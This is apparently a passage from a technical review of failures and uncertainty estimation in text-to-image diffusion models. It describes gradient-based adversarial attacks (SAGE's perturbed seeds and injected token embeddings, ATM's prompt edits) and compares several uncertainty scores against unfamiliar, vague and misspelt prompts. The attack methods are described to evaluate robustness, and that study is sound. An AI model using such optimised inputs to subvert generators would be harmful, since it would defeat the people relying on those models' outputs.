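Liu and colleagues attribute some of the action failures to scenes that are rare in real life, such as a cat teaching a horse to walk, and call these cases out-of-distribution. A prompt can therefore be both adversarial and out-of-distribution, which makes the two harder to separate in a test.

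### Seeds that fail on an ordinary prompt

SAGE can also leave "A photo of a cat" alone and change the starting noise. It adds a pattern $d_z$ to a random seed, with no entry of the pattern larger than 1 in either direction. The gradient has to travel back from the finished picture through many denoising steps and almost vanishes on the way. During the search, SAGE therefore feeds the pattern in a second time, late in the process:

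$$z_t^{*}=0.9\,z_t+0.1\,d_z$$

This gives the gradient a short path back to $d_z$. SAGE removes the shortcut before it generates the final image, so the failure has to come from the altered seed. Liu and colleagues compared 256,000 pairs of images generated with and without the shortcut, and the classifier's top category differed in only 0.02% of the pairs.

Some failing seeds gave distorted images with no recognisable cat, while others gave a natural-looking picture of a typical background without the requested object, such as a road with no car. The 80.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the table includes both kinds. A search for only natural-looking failures succeeded in 32.0% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 41.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 96.5% on GLIDE, as judged by the classifiers.

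An OOD test could catch such seeds only if they are unusual as noise. Generators draw their starting noise from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Liu and colleagues used the Shapiro–Wilk test to check whether seeds fit this distribution, and also looked at their mean and variance. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, they classed 12.7% of SAGE's failing seeds as probable outliers, compared with 75.0% of seeds from a standard attack without the shortcut. People confirmed a failure in only 12.5% of the standard attack's searches.

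The test is designed to reject about 5% of ordinary seeds. As a detector, it would flag roughly one in eight failing seeds and one in twenty good seeds, so it would miss most failures.

That doesn't prove the other seven seeds are typical. The Shapiro–Wilk test depends only on the values in the noise, not on their positions. A random seed that passes the test would still pass if its numbers were sorted from smallest to largest and written back row by row, although a generator would almost never draw such a seed by chance. A test of the spatial pattern might catch more of SAGE's seeds.

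Liu and colleagues also conclude that ordinary sampling can produce the distorted images. Around each seed that gave one, they found a connected region in which every sample gave a similar distortion, even with other prompts. The probability of landing in such a region is above zero, but it could be tiny. A latent with 64 by 64 positions and four numbers at each has 16,384 dimensions. Even a box that covers the central 90% of the distribution in every dimension has a probability of $0.9^{16384}$, or about $10^{-750}$.

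Random sampling gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues report that it also produces distorted images, but they give a rate only for natural-looking images unrelated to the prompt. They took five objects that SAGE had identified as fragile (umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp) and generated 5,000 images of each. The object was missing from 2.7% of the images by Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% by version 1.5 and 50.5% by GLIDE. These seeds were drawn from the usual Gaussian, so no test of the noise could identify them as coming from a different distribution. The prompts were very plain, so an out-of-distribution test on the text would not have helped either.

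### An added embedding that overrides the prompt

The last type of failure comes from appending one artificial token to the prompt. SAGE optimises the token's vector without pulling it towards any real word. When appended to "A photo of a cat", one such vector made Stable Diffusion draw a car every time. Appending the actual word "car" tends to produce both a cat and a car. Some of the vectors worked across many prompts.

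The altered cat prompt had a CLIP similarity of 0.742 to the original and 0.546 to "A photo of a car", so a check that compared the encoded prompts would have put it closer to the original. However, an ordinary user cannot type a vector into a text box, so this failure mainly concerns people who can run the model themselves.

### How ATM edits a prompt

ATM handles the problem of discrete words differently. It learns a score $\omega_i$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt that it may change, and turns the scores into weights with a function called the Gumbel-Softmax:

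$$w_i=\frac{\exp\left((\omega_i+g_i)/T\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left((\omega_j+g_j)/T\right)}$$

The $g_i$ are random numbers that make the search try different words, and $T$ is a temperature. The generator receives the weighted average of the word vectors, so a small change in a score changes the prompt only slightly, and the gradient can guide the search. A low temperature makes the average nearly a single word. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the random numbers are added, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At 0.25, the first word has a weight of 0.98.

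ATM protects the noun that names the subject and may replace other words or add new ones. It then generates an image, passes it to a CLIP classifier and lowers the following loss:

$$\ell=\max\left(0,\;h_y-\max_{i\neq y}h_i+\kappa\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the classifier's score for the right class, $h_i$ is its score for another class, and $\kappa$ is a margin, which Du and colleagues set to 30. If the right class is "salmon" and the classifier scores it 25 and the next class 15, the loss is 40. If an edit reverses the two scores, the loss falls to 20. The loss reaches zero only when another class leads "salmon" by at least 30.

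Two further terms keep the text close to normal. A fluency term rewards words to which a language model assigns high probability at that point, and the other term rewards similarity in meaning to the original prompt. On long prompts, ATM succeeded 91.3% of the time without these terms and 81.2% with both. The CLIP similarity between the original and edited prompts rose from 0.37 to 0.84. The fluency term alone raised it to 0.79. Some of the published prompts are still garbled.

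After 100 search steps, ATM samples up to 100 candidate prompts and keeps those whose images the classifier misclassifies. Du and colleagues ran it on short and long prompts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and compared it with random edits.

| | Random edits | ATM |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts ("A photo of a ...") | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Long prompts (descriptions by GPT-4) | 41.4% | 81.2% |

The search nearly doubles the success rate on long prompts but adds only 12 percentage points on short ones. Du and colleagues say this is because short prompts are fragile. Their definition of success may also be easy to satisfy, since it requires only that some other class get the top score. If a prompt asks for a zebra and a giraffe and the generator draws both well, the classifier may still score "giraffe" highest, and the attack on the zebra would count as a success.

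Some edits also change what the prompt asks for. In one long description of a warthog, ATM changed "a wild pig species" to "a wild rhino species", so a picture of a rhino is a fair response. Zhang and colleagues raised the same objection to keyword edits. ATM's rates are therefore best read as how often an edit changes the classifier's answer, which is an upper limit on how often the generator made a mistake.

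Du and colleagues also tried some of the prompts on DALL·E 2 and Midjourney. They show examples that worked but give no success rate.

### Why subjects disappear or merge

Du and colleagues describe four patterns in the failures, the last of which is in the supplement in the published version. One pattern arises because some subjects take shape in fewer denoising steps than others. When a prompt contains two subjects, the one that forms faster may set the image's outline and leave no room for the other. In their example, a mountain disappears from the image when the last word of its description changes from "peak" to "peafowl".

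Subjects with similar outlines can also merge. The prompt "A silver salmon and a feather" produces a feather in the shape of a salmon. To test the explanation, Du and colleagues started to generate a salmon and switched the prompt to "a photo of a feather" about eight steps in. The result closely resembled the merged picture. The same switch from a salmon to a magician produced nothing like a magician, and the two do not merge when they share a prompt.

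Reordering the words in a prompt can also change the pictures, even when the meaning stays the same to a human reader, as in a request for a cat, a pistol and clogs.

The remaining pattern comes from words with two meanings. "A photo of a bat" produces a picture of the animal. ATM keeps "bat" and extends the prompt to "A photo of a bat and a ball". The word "ball" shifts the vector for "bat" towards the sporting sense, and the new picture shows a stick-like object instead of the animal. A map of the cross-attention weights links "bat" to that object, which indicates that the generator drew the word's other meaning rather than ignoring it. Someone who typed the longer prompt would probably be satisfied with the picture, which counts as a failure only because the search began with the animal.

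### Failures that recur and failures that vary

A prompt can fail in much the same way on nearly every seed, or it can give very different pictures from one seed to the next. The fighting fish prompt fails consistently, since 97 images in 100 lack the cat and the generator consistently draws a type of fish. The bat and ball prompt seems to vary more with the seed. Du and colleagues generated 100 images each for "bat", "baseball bat" and "bat and a ball", encoded them with CLIP and plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE. The images for "bat and a ball" spread out furthest and almost surrounded the other two groups. This spread is only suggestive, because t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully.

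The failure rate does not settle which kind a prompt belongs to. If a cat is missing from 97% of images, the other content could be 97 similar fish or 97 unrelated scenes. Even for the single question of whether the cat is there, failure and variation come apart. With a failure rate of $p$, the variance of the answer across seeds is $p(1-p)$:

| Prompt on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Failure rate | Variance |
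|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a cat fighting fish" | 97% | 0.03 |
| "A photo of a cat chasing dogs" | 66% | 0.22 |
| "A photo of a cat playing with dogs" | 29% | 0.21 |

The failure rates are from Liu and colleagues. The prompt that fails most often has the lowest variance, and a prompt that failed on only 3% of seeds would have the same variance. The two prompts with dogs have almost equal variances, although one fails more than twice as often. To detect these failures, a score based on how much the images differ would have to use something other than whether the cat is present.

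### What later work found on newer generators

In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger search than SAGE or ATM, without gradients, on two generators that are also several years old. They combined each of 758 things with up to two of 437 attributes, generated 25 images per combination and had a vision-language model check them. If "dog" failed, they skipped "jumping dog", so that each recorded failure was as simple as possible. They found 247,430 failing combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo's total is higher because it failed less often on simple requests, so the search went further. Without any attribute, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of the 758 things and SDXL Turbo on 91.

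A combination counted as failing when fewer than 80% of the checks passed, so the list mixes recurring failures with occasional ones, such as a clock and background whose colours Stable Diffusion 1.5 got right 57% of the time. The count of failing combinations may also be too high, because the checker agreed with people on 84% of attributes. If most of the disagreements were good images that the checker rejected, even a generator that never got an attribute wrong would score close to the 80% threshold.

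Chen and colleagues also counted how often the failing things appeared in a sample of a million items from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data. The failing things were rarer on average than the others, as one would expect if unfamiliarity causes failures. But some common ones also failed, including "badminton" and "sensor", and an OOD test would not have predicted those failures.

The newer generators Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 still fail on some simple requests. In case studies by Chen and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 often drew a red tomato when the prompt asked for a pink one, though it could draw a purple one. For *FineGRAIN* (2025), Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues wrote 25 to 30 difficult prompts for each of 27 types of failure and had people judge the images from five open generators. Average success rates ranged from 21.1% for the weakest generator to 51.0% for Flux. Flux gave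 objects the right colours for 93.3% of the relevant prompts but succeeded on only half of those about spatial relations. All five generators failed every counting prompt.

Counting was also among the worst groups in SAGE's results, and it remains difficult. *Diff-Aid* (2026) proposes a way to make generators follow prompts more closely, but in the failure cases it shows, no image has exactly the five stop signs requested, with or without the new method. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, the two strongest generators in its comparison, lose points mainly by drawing the right kind of object in the wrong number. The weaker Ideogram 3.0 more often leaves out a requested element, which is the failure that SAGE and ATM were designed to find.

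## Can uncertainty be read from the finished images?

SAGE and ATM could recognise a failure because each prompt named a known object for which they had a classifier. An operator who receives arbitrary prompts needs a score that does not depend on knowing the object in advance. Franchi and colleagues compare four scores that start from a finished image. DDPM-OOD, LMD and 2XDM compare this image with other images. Their own method, PUNC, uses a vision-language model to describe the image and then compares the description with the prompt.

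### Comparing pictures with pictures

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, designed DDPM-OOD to decide whether a given image resembles a diffusion model's training data. The method adds noise to the image $x_0$ and has the model remove it again:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the original image remains at half its strength. The model can restore almost any picture that has very little noise, but at full noise there is nothing left to restore, so it produces a new picture. At intermediate noise levels, it has to fill in the lost detail from what it learned in training, so an unfamiliar picture should come back changed.

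The best noise level differs between datasets, so Graham and colleagues use 100 levels and average the results. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. DDPM-OOD then distinguished these photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 97.9%, but from celebrity faces with an AUROC of only 68.5%.

With a 100-step sampler, the averaging takes about 50 times as much computation as generating one image. A reconstruction from the lowest noise level takes one step, the next takes two, and so on up to 100, for a total of 5,050 runs of the network. *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models* (2023) applied the procedure to latent diffusion models, the type that Franchi and colleagues test.

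A prompt doesn't come with an image to test, so Franchi and colleagues generate one from it and apply DDPM-OOD to the result. This could matter a lot, because the original method tests images from outside the generator, whereas here the generator reconstructs its own output. If it produces a convincing stranger in place of a politician who wasn't in its training data, it may well reconstruct the stranger perfectly.

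LMD masks parts of the picture and has the generator repaint them, using several mask patterns. If the picture resembles the generator's training images, the repainted version should be close to the original. The adapted version of LMD also starts from a generated picture, so it has the same weakness.

2XDM generates two images from the same prompt with different noise seeds and measures how much they differ. Unlike the method of Berry and colleagues, which compares components inside a model, 2XDM works with any generator, including the one-step SDXS. DDPM-OOD and LMD need a generator with several steps, so their results cover only the other three generators.

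All three scores need a measure of how far apart two pictures are. One is the mean squared error over the $D$ values that make up a picture:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

The other measure, LPIPS, passes both pictures through a trained image network and measures the distance between the network's internal features. It matches people's judgements of similarity more closely, but it still compares appearance, so two correct pictures of a zebra in different poses can be far apart.

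| Score | What it compares | Work for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | a picture and its reconstructions from noise | about 50 generations with the original settings |
| LMD | a picture and its repainted copies | one generation, plus one repainting per mask |
| 2XDM | two pictures from different seeds | two generations |
| PUNC | the prompt and a caption of one picture | one generation and one caption |

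### Comparing the prompt with a caption

PUNC generates one image from the prompt, asks a vision-language model to describe it, and calculates the similarity between the prompt and the caption. Low similarity counts as high uncertainty. Because PUNC compares only text, a zebra whose stripes have swapped colours should get much the same caption as an ordinary zebra.

Comparing captions of the images with the prompt can also expose mistakes that a generator makes consistently. If the prompt mentions a cat and the generator draws a fighting fish for nearly every seed, two of its pictures may look alike, but neither caption should mention a cat.

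Franchi and colleagues argue that PUNC can also separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the prompt contains a set of concepts $P$ and the picture a set $I$. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|P\cap I|}{|P|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|P\cap I|}{|I|}$$

A generator that hasn't learned a concept should leave it out of the image, which lowers recall, so low recall would indicate epistemic uncertainty. A vague prompt forces the generator to add things that aren't in the prompt, which lowers precision, so low precision would indicate aleatoric uncertainty.

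Low precision can also come from missing knowledge, because generators often replace an unknown concept instead of leaving it out. If the prompt is "Kishida Fumio at a desk" and the picture shows another man at a desk, the prompt and the picture each contain two concepts but share only the desk, so recall and precision are both 50%.

PUNC also uses only one image, so it cannot measure the spread that defines aleatoric uncertainty in the variance formula. It measures how far that image departs from the prompt and uses the direction of the departure to infer the cause.

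Since nobody can count the concepts in a picture directly, PUNC uses standard text measures as substitutes. ROUGE-n counts matching sequences of $n$ words. With $C$ for the caption and $R$ for the prompt, it is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count}(g,C),\text{count}(g,R))}{\sum_g \text{count}(g,C)},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count}(g,C),\text{count}(g,R))}{\sum_g \text{count}(g,R)}$$

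where $g$ runs over the word sequences. ROUGE-L instead finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing for gaps. It divides the length of that series by the length of the caption for precision, or of the prompt for recall.

For example, the caption "in deep snow sits a brown dog" contains four of the six words in the prompt "a red fox in deep snow", so ROUGE-1 recall is 67%, and precision is 4/7, or 57%. The longest sequence of words they share in the same order is "in deep snow", so ROUGE-L recall is 50% and precision is 43%. Neither measure gives "fox" more weight than "a", although the missing fox matters most.

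BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model turns each token into a vector, and every token is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other text:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max_{r\in R}\cos(c,r),\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_{c\in C}\cos(r,c)$$

BERTScore would give "fox" partial credit for "dog" and more for "vixen". This makes it more tolerant of rewording and of pictures that show a related but wrong animal.

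### Results on unfamiliar domains

Franchi and colleagues tested the scores on prompts that a generator should handle well and prompts that it should handle poorly. Their normal set has 20,000 detailed descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for ImageNet photographs. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, they took images from three domains that are rare in LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned images used to train many generators. They used LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, to caption 20,000 remote-sensing images, 10,000 microscope images and 5,000 textures, then used the captions as prompts.

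The table shows the average AUROC for telling these prompts from normal ones. The captioner for PUNC is Molmo.

| | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUNC, ROUGE-L recall | 90.8% | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| DDPM-OOD, squared error | 66.3% | 73.1% | 72.6% |
| DDPM-OOD, LPIPS | 21.7% | 82.6% | 37.7% |
| LMD, squared error | 56.2% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| LMD, LPIPS | 22.8% | 85.4% | 41.9% |
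| 2XDM, squared error | 46.6% | 38.6% | 52.4% |
| 2XDM, LPIPS | 23.9% | 40.6% | 32.1% |

PUNC leads clearly on microscopy and narrowly on remote sensing, but loses to DDPM-OOD on textures. The averages for DDPM-OOD and LMD exclude SDXS, but this makes little difference to the comparison. Without SDXS, PUNC's averages would be 91.8%, 88.8% and 60.8%.

PUNC's lead on remote sensing comes from one generator, PixArt-Σ, where it reached 97.0% and the best image-based score reached 90.7%. The best image-based scores beat PUNC by 2.5 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.9 on SDXL. However, an operator would have to choose a score before seeing these results, and PUNC was more dependable across generators in the two domains where it worked.

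The texture average also obscures a large difference between generators. PUNC's AUROC was 84.1% on PixArt-Σ but between 45.6% and 50.7% on the others, which is about chance. Franchi and colleagues suggest that the generators may have seen textures in training after all. If so, the test's labels for textures are unreliable, and a low AUROC could mean either that PUNC failed or that the prompts were familiar.

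Even on microscopy, PUNC makes many errors. Its FPR95 there was 40.8%, so a threshold that correctly identifies 95% of one class misclassifies about two in five of the other, whichever class is treated as positive.

### Why unfamiliar pictures can look certain

Several image-based AUROCs are far below 50%, so the unfamiliar prompts got lower uncertainty scores than the normal ones. The most extreme case is LMD with LPIPS on SDXL, at 5.8% for microscopy. Reversing the score would give 94.2%, but the same score on the same generator reached 86.6% for remote sensing without being reversed. An operator who didn't know what kind of unfamiliar prompt to expect couldn't tell whether to reverse the score.

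Reconstruction methods had this problem before anyone applied them to prompts. In the tests by Graham and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 3.2% when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. *DUO* (2026) offers an explanation for diffusion models by dividing the difference in reconstruction error into two parts:

$$\text{error}_{\text{OOD}}-\text{error}_{\text{normal}}=B+M$$

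$B$ is the difference in error between OOD and normal images that would remain if each kind had a model trained on it. It is negative when the OOD images are easier to denoise. $M$ is the extra error from using a model trained on the wrong images, and it is never negative. For instance, if normal images have an error of 10 and OOD images would have an error of 6 with their own model, $B$ is −4. If $M$ is 2, the OOD images have an error of 8 and still look more familiar than the normal ones.

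Pictures of house numbers are also easy to denoise because they are simple. When *DUO* compared them with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, the extra error offset only 18% to 51% of this advantage. A generated microscope picture with round blobs on a black background may be easy to denoise for the same reason. Because the generator produced that picture itself, the extra error could be small, and the score would then mostly measure how simple the picture is.

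A similar effect could explain the low AUROCs of 2XDM, since two simple pictures of pale blobs can look alike. Franchi and colleagues also tried seven images per prompt, which gives 21 pairs instead of one, though apparently only for PixArt-Σ. With LPIPS, the AUROC for microscopy fell from 24.3% to 11.6%. If the low figure had been an accident of comparing only two seeds, more images should have moved it towards 50%. The pictures for unfamiliar prompts seem to be more alike than those for normal ones, so consistency is a poor sign here that a prompt is familiar.

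Comparing images by meaning instead of appearance helps somewhat. When Franchi and colleagues compared two pictures by their CLIP vectors, the AUROC rose from 35.4% to 62.8% for microscopy and from 56.5% to 66.0% for remote sensing, but fell slightly for textures. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found a larger benefit on small photographs. The pixel errors of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped almost completely, while errors in a pretrained network's features separated them well.

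The choice between squared error and LPIPS therefore matters, and combining them didn't resolve it. Franchi and colleagues found that DDPM-OOD had an AUROC of 66.3% for microscopy with squared error, 21.7% with LPIPS and 66.2% with both. LPIPS hardly affected the combined score, perhaps because Franchi and colleagues added the two without rescaling them. Graham and colleagues put both on a common scale before averaging them.

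### What the captioner contributes

PUNC's results depend heavily on which model writes the captions. Franchi and colleagues repeated the test with LLaVA-NeXT and with Llama 3.2 Vision, a slightly larger model from Meta, keeping the generators and prompts the same.

| Captioner (ROUGE-L recall) | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 90.8% | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.0% | 65.1% | 41.1% |
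| Llama 3.2 Vision | 47.0% | 53.8% | 52.5% |

On microscopy images, changing the captioner can turn a good detector into one that does no better than chance, so the score cannot depend on the generator alone. Some of the difference may come from how well each captioner recognises a microscope image, but the published examples suggest that wording matters too.

LLaVA-NeXT wrote the OOD prompts, so when it also writes the captions it may repeat its own phrases, which raises recall and makes an unfamiliar prompt look familiar. For an SDXL image of a tissue sample, LLaVA-NeXT's caption began with a sentence copied word for word from the prompt. Molmo's caption for the same image used quite different words, describing red oval objects with white patterns.

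The prompts' wording could also explain the poor results on textures. Every published OOD prompt opens with a label such as "This is a texture image." In two of the three distinct texture prompts, the next sentence begins with "The photo shows a close-up of", and Molmo tends to begin its captions of textures almost the same way. The microscope and remote-sensing prompts continue differently after their labels. There are too few examples to establish this, but rewriting all the prompts in one style and repeating the test would show how much of the AUROC comes from the images.

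Some prompts also contain text that no picture could show. One remote-sensing prompt has 58 words, many of them about what the image might represent or why it is hard to analyse. A generator could draw the right dark, blurred pattern and still get low recall, because nothing in the image would lead the captioner to produce those words.

Shared common words have the opposite effect and can raise the score of a wrong image. For a 46-word prompt about a tissue sample, SDXS produced an image that Molmo described as colourful rocks or crystals. The 123-word caption contains nothing about tissue, cells or microscopes. Yet 17 of the prompt's words match, counting "a" five times, "of" three times and "the" twice, so ROUGE-1 recall is 37%.

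Captioners can also describe things that are not in the image. For example, Molmo described the smaller spheres inside a spherical structure as moving, although the picture was still. These false details lower precision even if the generator made no error.

Averaging over captioners reduces the dependence on any one of them. Franchi and colleagues combined the BERTScore recall from LLaVA-NeXT, Molmo and Qwen2-VL, again apparently on PixArt-Σ only. The AUROC for textures rose from 84.4% with Molmo alone to 91.2%, with smaller gains in the other domains. The combination needs three captions per picture, and on remote sensing it reached only 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for ROUGE-L recall with Molmo alone.

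A more direct approach is to ask the vision-language model whether a particular concept is in the picture. Franchi and colleagues did this for well-known cartoon and film characters. Molmo found Mickey Mouse in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures 86% of the time, but Donald Duck only 8% of the time. The other three generators drew a recognisable Donald Duck at least 90% of the time. A yes-or-no question avoids the problem of wording, but it requires knowing which concept to ask about.

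Another limitation is that Franchi and colleagues worked mainly with English prompts. If a user enters a Finnish prompt and the captioner describes the image in English, the prompt and caption will share almost no words, even when the image fits the prompt.

### Vague prompts or short prompts?

PUNC performs best on vague prompts, where ROUGE-1 precision has an AUROC of 99.99%. The 2,000 prompts in this set fill templates such as "An image of ..." with the name of an ImageNet class. Franchi and colleagues treat them as a test of aleatoric uncertainty, because such short prompts leave most of the picture unspecified.

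But the vague prompts are also much shorter than the normal ones, and ROUGE precision depends on length. "An image of tiger shark" has five words. If Molmo writes a 60-word caption, at most five of those words can match, so precision cannot exceed 5/60, or 8.3%, however good the picture is. Molmo's published captions range from 54 words to about 160, which would put the limit for this prompt between 3% and 9%.

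Precision against a long prompt easily exceeds that limit. The caption about colourful rocks had a precision of 17/123, or 13.8%, against the prompt about tissue. By this measure, a completely wrong picture for a long prompt scores as more certain than a perfect picture of a tiger shark. The normal prompts are detailed descriptions, so their captions should also match many common words. Counting the words in each prompt might separate the two sets just as well, without generating any pictures.

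The choice of captioner hardly matters here, although it mattered a lot for microscopy. ROUGE-1 precision has an AUROC of at least 98.7% with all three captioners, as would be expected if the score depends mainly on prompt length.

Recall gives the opposite result. Franchi and colleagues report that on vague prompts, the AUROC for BERTScore recall is only 0.06 times the AUROC for precision. Since no AUROC can exceed 100%, recall's must be about 6% or less, so it almost always ranks vague prompts as more certain than normal ones. The researchers take this as evidence that precision suits aleatoric uncertainty and recall suits epistemic uncertainty. The pattern fits the argument about concepts, because a vague prompt contains few concepts for a caption to leave out. But length could also explain it, since a long caption can easily cover a five-word prompt.

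BERTScore precision should be a better test, because any number of caption words can match the same prompt word. Its AUROC on vague prompts averages 59.0%, and is only 37.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Taken at face value, these results mean most of the near-perfect detection disappears without the strict limit on matches.

The figure is in doubt because the BERTScore precision results are identical for Molmo and Llama 3.2 Vision on every generator, for vague, adversarial and misspelt prompts alike. Two different captioners would not produce the same numbers to two decimal places, so one set is probably a copy of the other. With LLaVA-NeXT, BERTScore precision reaches 99.0%. That could reflect real ambiguity, but BERTScore doesn't entirely remove the effect of length. It matches each word of the caption to the closest word in the prompt, and a five-word prompt offers fewer good matches than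 a sixty-word one.

Short but specific prompts would make a useful control. "The Mona Lisa" is only three words long, but most people would expect the same picture from it. If PUNC gave it a high uncertainty score, the score would be reflecting length, and a low score for a long, vague prompt would point the same way. For now, the near-perfect AUROC shows that PUNC's scores separate these two sets of prompts, but gives little reason to think they measure ambiguity.

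2XDM measures variation between pictures directly and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt in this way. Its average AUROC on the vague set is 58.7% with squared error and 51.0% with LPIPS. Both measures are crude and may have missed real variation in meaning, but these scores don't independently support PUNC's result.

### Misspelt and incomplete prompts

Franchi and colleagues also had a Llama model add spelling and grammar mistakes to the normal prompts, and made a second set by removing half the words at random. ROUGE-L precision had an average AUROC of about 34% on both sets, so it tended to rank the damaged prompts as more certain than the originals. Misspelt words should lower precision because they match nothing in a caption, so something else must have raised it, perhaps a change in length when Llama rewrote the prompts.

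BERTScore precision did better, averaging about 74% on both sets, and Franchi and colleagues recommend it for errors of this kind. However, the 74% figure comes from the same duplicated results, and with LLaVA-NeXT the average was only 40.3% for misspelt prompts and 42.5% for those with missing words. On the 1,000 adversarial prompts in Franchi and colleagues' collection, PUNC's averages with Molmo were 66% to 67%.

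PUNC's AUROCs with Molmo are also strangely close on the two sets, differing by less than 0.3 percentage points on each generator. Removing half the words of a prompt should change ROUGE precision considerably, and 2XDM's result on SDXS with squared error did change, from 34.0% to 55.9%. PUNC may have run on nearly the same prompts both times, in which case its results are weak evidence about the effect of missing words.

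## Can uncertainty be read from inside the model?

PUNC's results depended on which model wrote the captions. Epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement between equally plausible models, also cannot be seen directly in the finished pictures of a single generator. Training several large generators to measure this disagreement is expensive. Berry and colleagues put the cost at about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000, per generator.

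Researchers have tried two main substitutes. Berry and colleagues compare components already inside one generator. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues make small random changes to a trained generator's parameters and compare the resulting pictures.

### Splitting a generator into its experts

EMoE, Berry and colleagues' method, works on generators that contain a mixture of experts. In these networks, some layers have several versions, called experts, and a router sets how much each one contributes. Most of the tests used a mixture of four public models from the Stable Diffusion family, one for photographs, one for anime and two for more artistic styles.

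This router needs no training. Each expert has a short text that lists what it draws well and badly, and the router compares the encoded text $\tau(\psi_i)$ with the encoded prompt $\tau(c)$:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\left(\tau(\psi_i)\cdot\tau(c)\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(\tau(\psi_j)\cdot\tau(c)\right)}$$

The generator normally mixes the outputs of two experts at each of these layers, using the weights $w_i$. EMoE instead keeps the outputs of all four experts separate at the first such layer, which is the first cross-attention layer of the U-Net. Each expert computes its own queries, keys and values, and its result then passes through the rest of the network on a separate path. Later expert layers mix their outputs as usual within each path.

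In the middle of the U-Net, every path has condensed the latent into a block of 1,280 × 8 × 8, or 81,920, numbers. EMoE takes the variance of each number across the $M$ paths and averages the variances:

$$EU(c)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{Var}_{i=1,\dots,M}\left(m_{i,d}\right)$$

Here $m_{i,d}$ is the $d$-th number on path $i$, and $D$ is 81,920. Apart from a constant factor, the score is the average squared distance between pairs of paths. EMoE computes it during the first denoising step, when the latent is still almost pure noise, so an operator could reject a prompt before the generator produces an image.

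All the paths must start from the same noise. Suppose two experts produce the following values for one of the 81,920 numbers:

| | Noise seed 1 | Noise seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 | 8 |
| Expert B | 4 | 10 |

With either seed, the experts differ by 2 and the variance between them is 1. If expert A ran on seed 1 and expert B on seed 2, the values would be 2 and 10 and the variance would be 16, mostly because of the noise. The law of total variance separates the two causes:

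$$\mathrm{Var}(m)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{Var}_i(m\mid z)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_z\left(\mathbb{E}_i[m\mid z]\right)$$

The first term is the disagreement between experts at a fixed seed $z$, averaged over seeds. The second is the variation that comes from changing the seed. In the example they are 1 and 9, which add up to 10, the variance of all four values.

EMoE uses only one seed per prompt, so it measures the disagreement for that seed, not the average in the first term. If the experts agreed unusually well on that seed, the prompt would look safer than it is. Repeating the first step with a few more seeds would reduce this risk with modest extra computation.

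It's less clear that the disagreement is epistemic uncertainty. The formula requires models sampled from those consistent with the training data, and Berry and colleagues say their experts are not such a sample. An anime model and a photographic model could disagree about a prompt just because they draw in different styles, even if both have learned it well. To check this, Berry and colleagues built a second mixture from versions 1.2 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which are much more alike. These experts' disagreement still tracked the match between text and image, so differences in style cannot be the whole explanation.

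All four paths also receive the same encoded prompt. If the text encoder maps an unusual prompt to the same vectors as an ordinary one, the experts cannot detect the difference.

### Small differences among English prompts

Berry and colleagues scored 40,000 English captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short descriptions, and divided the captions into quarters by uncertainty. They rated the images with CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the text; Image Reward, which estimates how well people would like the image as a response to the prompt; and Aesthetic Score, which rates the image's appeal regardless of the prompt.

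| Uncertainty | CLIP score | Image Reward | Aesthetic Score | Characters in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 31.58 | 0.292 | 5.76 | 53.1 |
| Second | 31.55 | 0.290 | 5.74 | 52.4 |
| Third | 31.41 | 0.273 | 5.73 | 52.2 |
| Highest quarter | 31.22 | 0.266 | 5.68 | 51.9 |

All three measures fall slightly but steadily as uncertainty rises. The CLIP score drops by 0.36 points, or about 1%. On 10,000 captions from CC3M, a set of captioned web images, it drops by 0.50.

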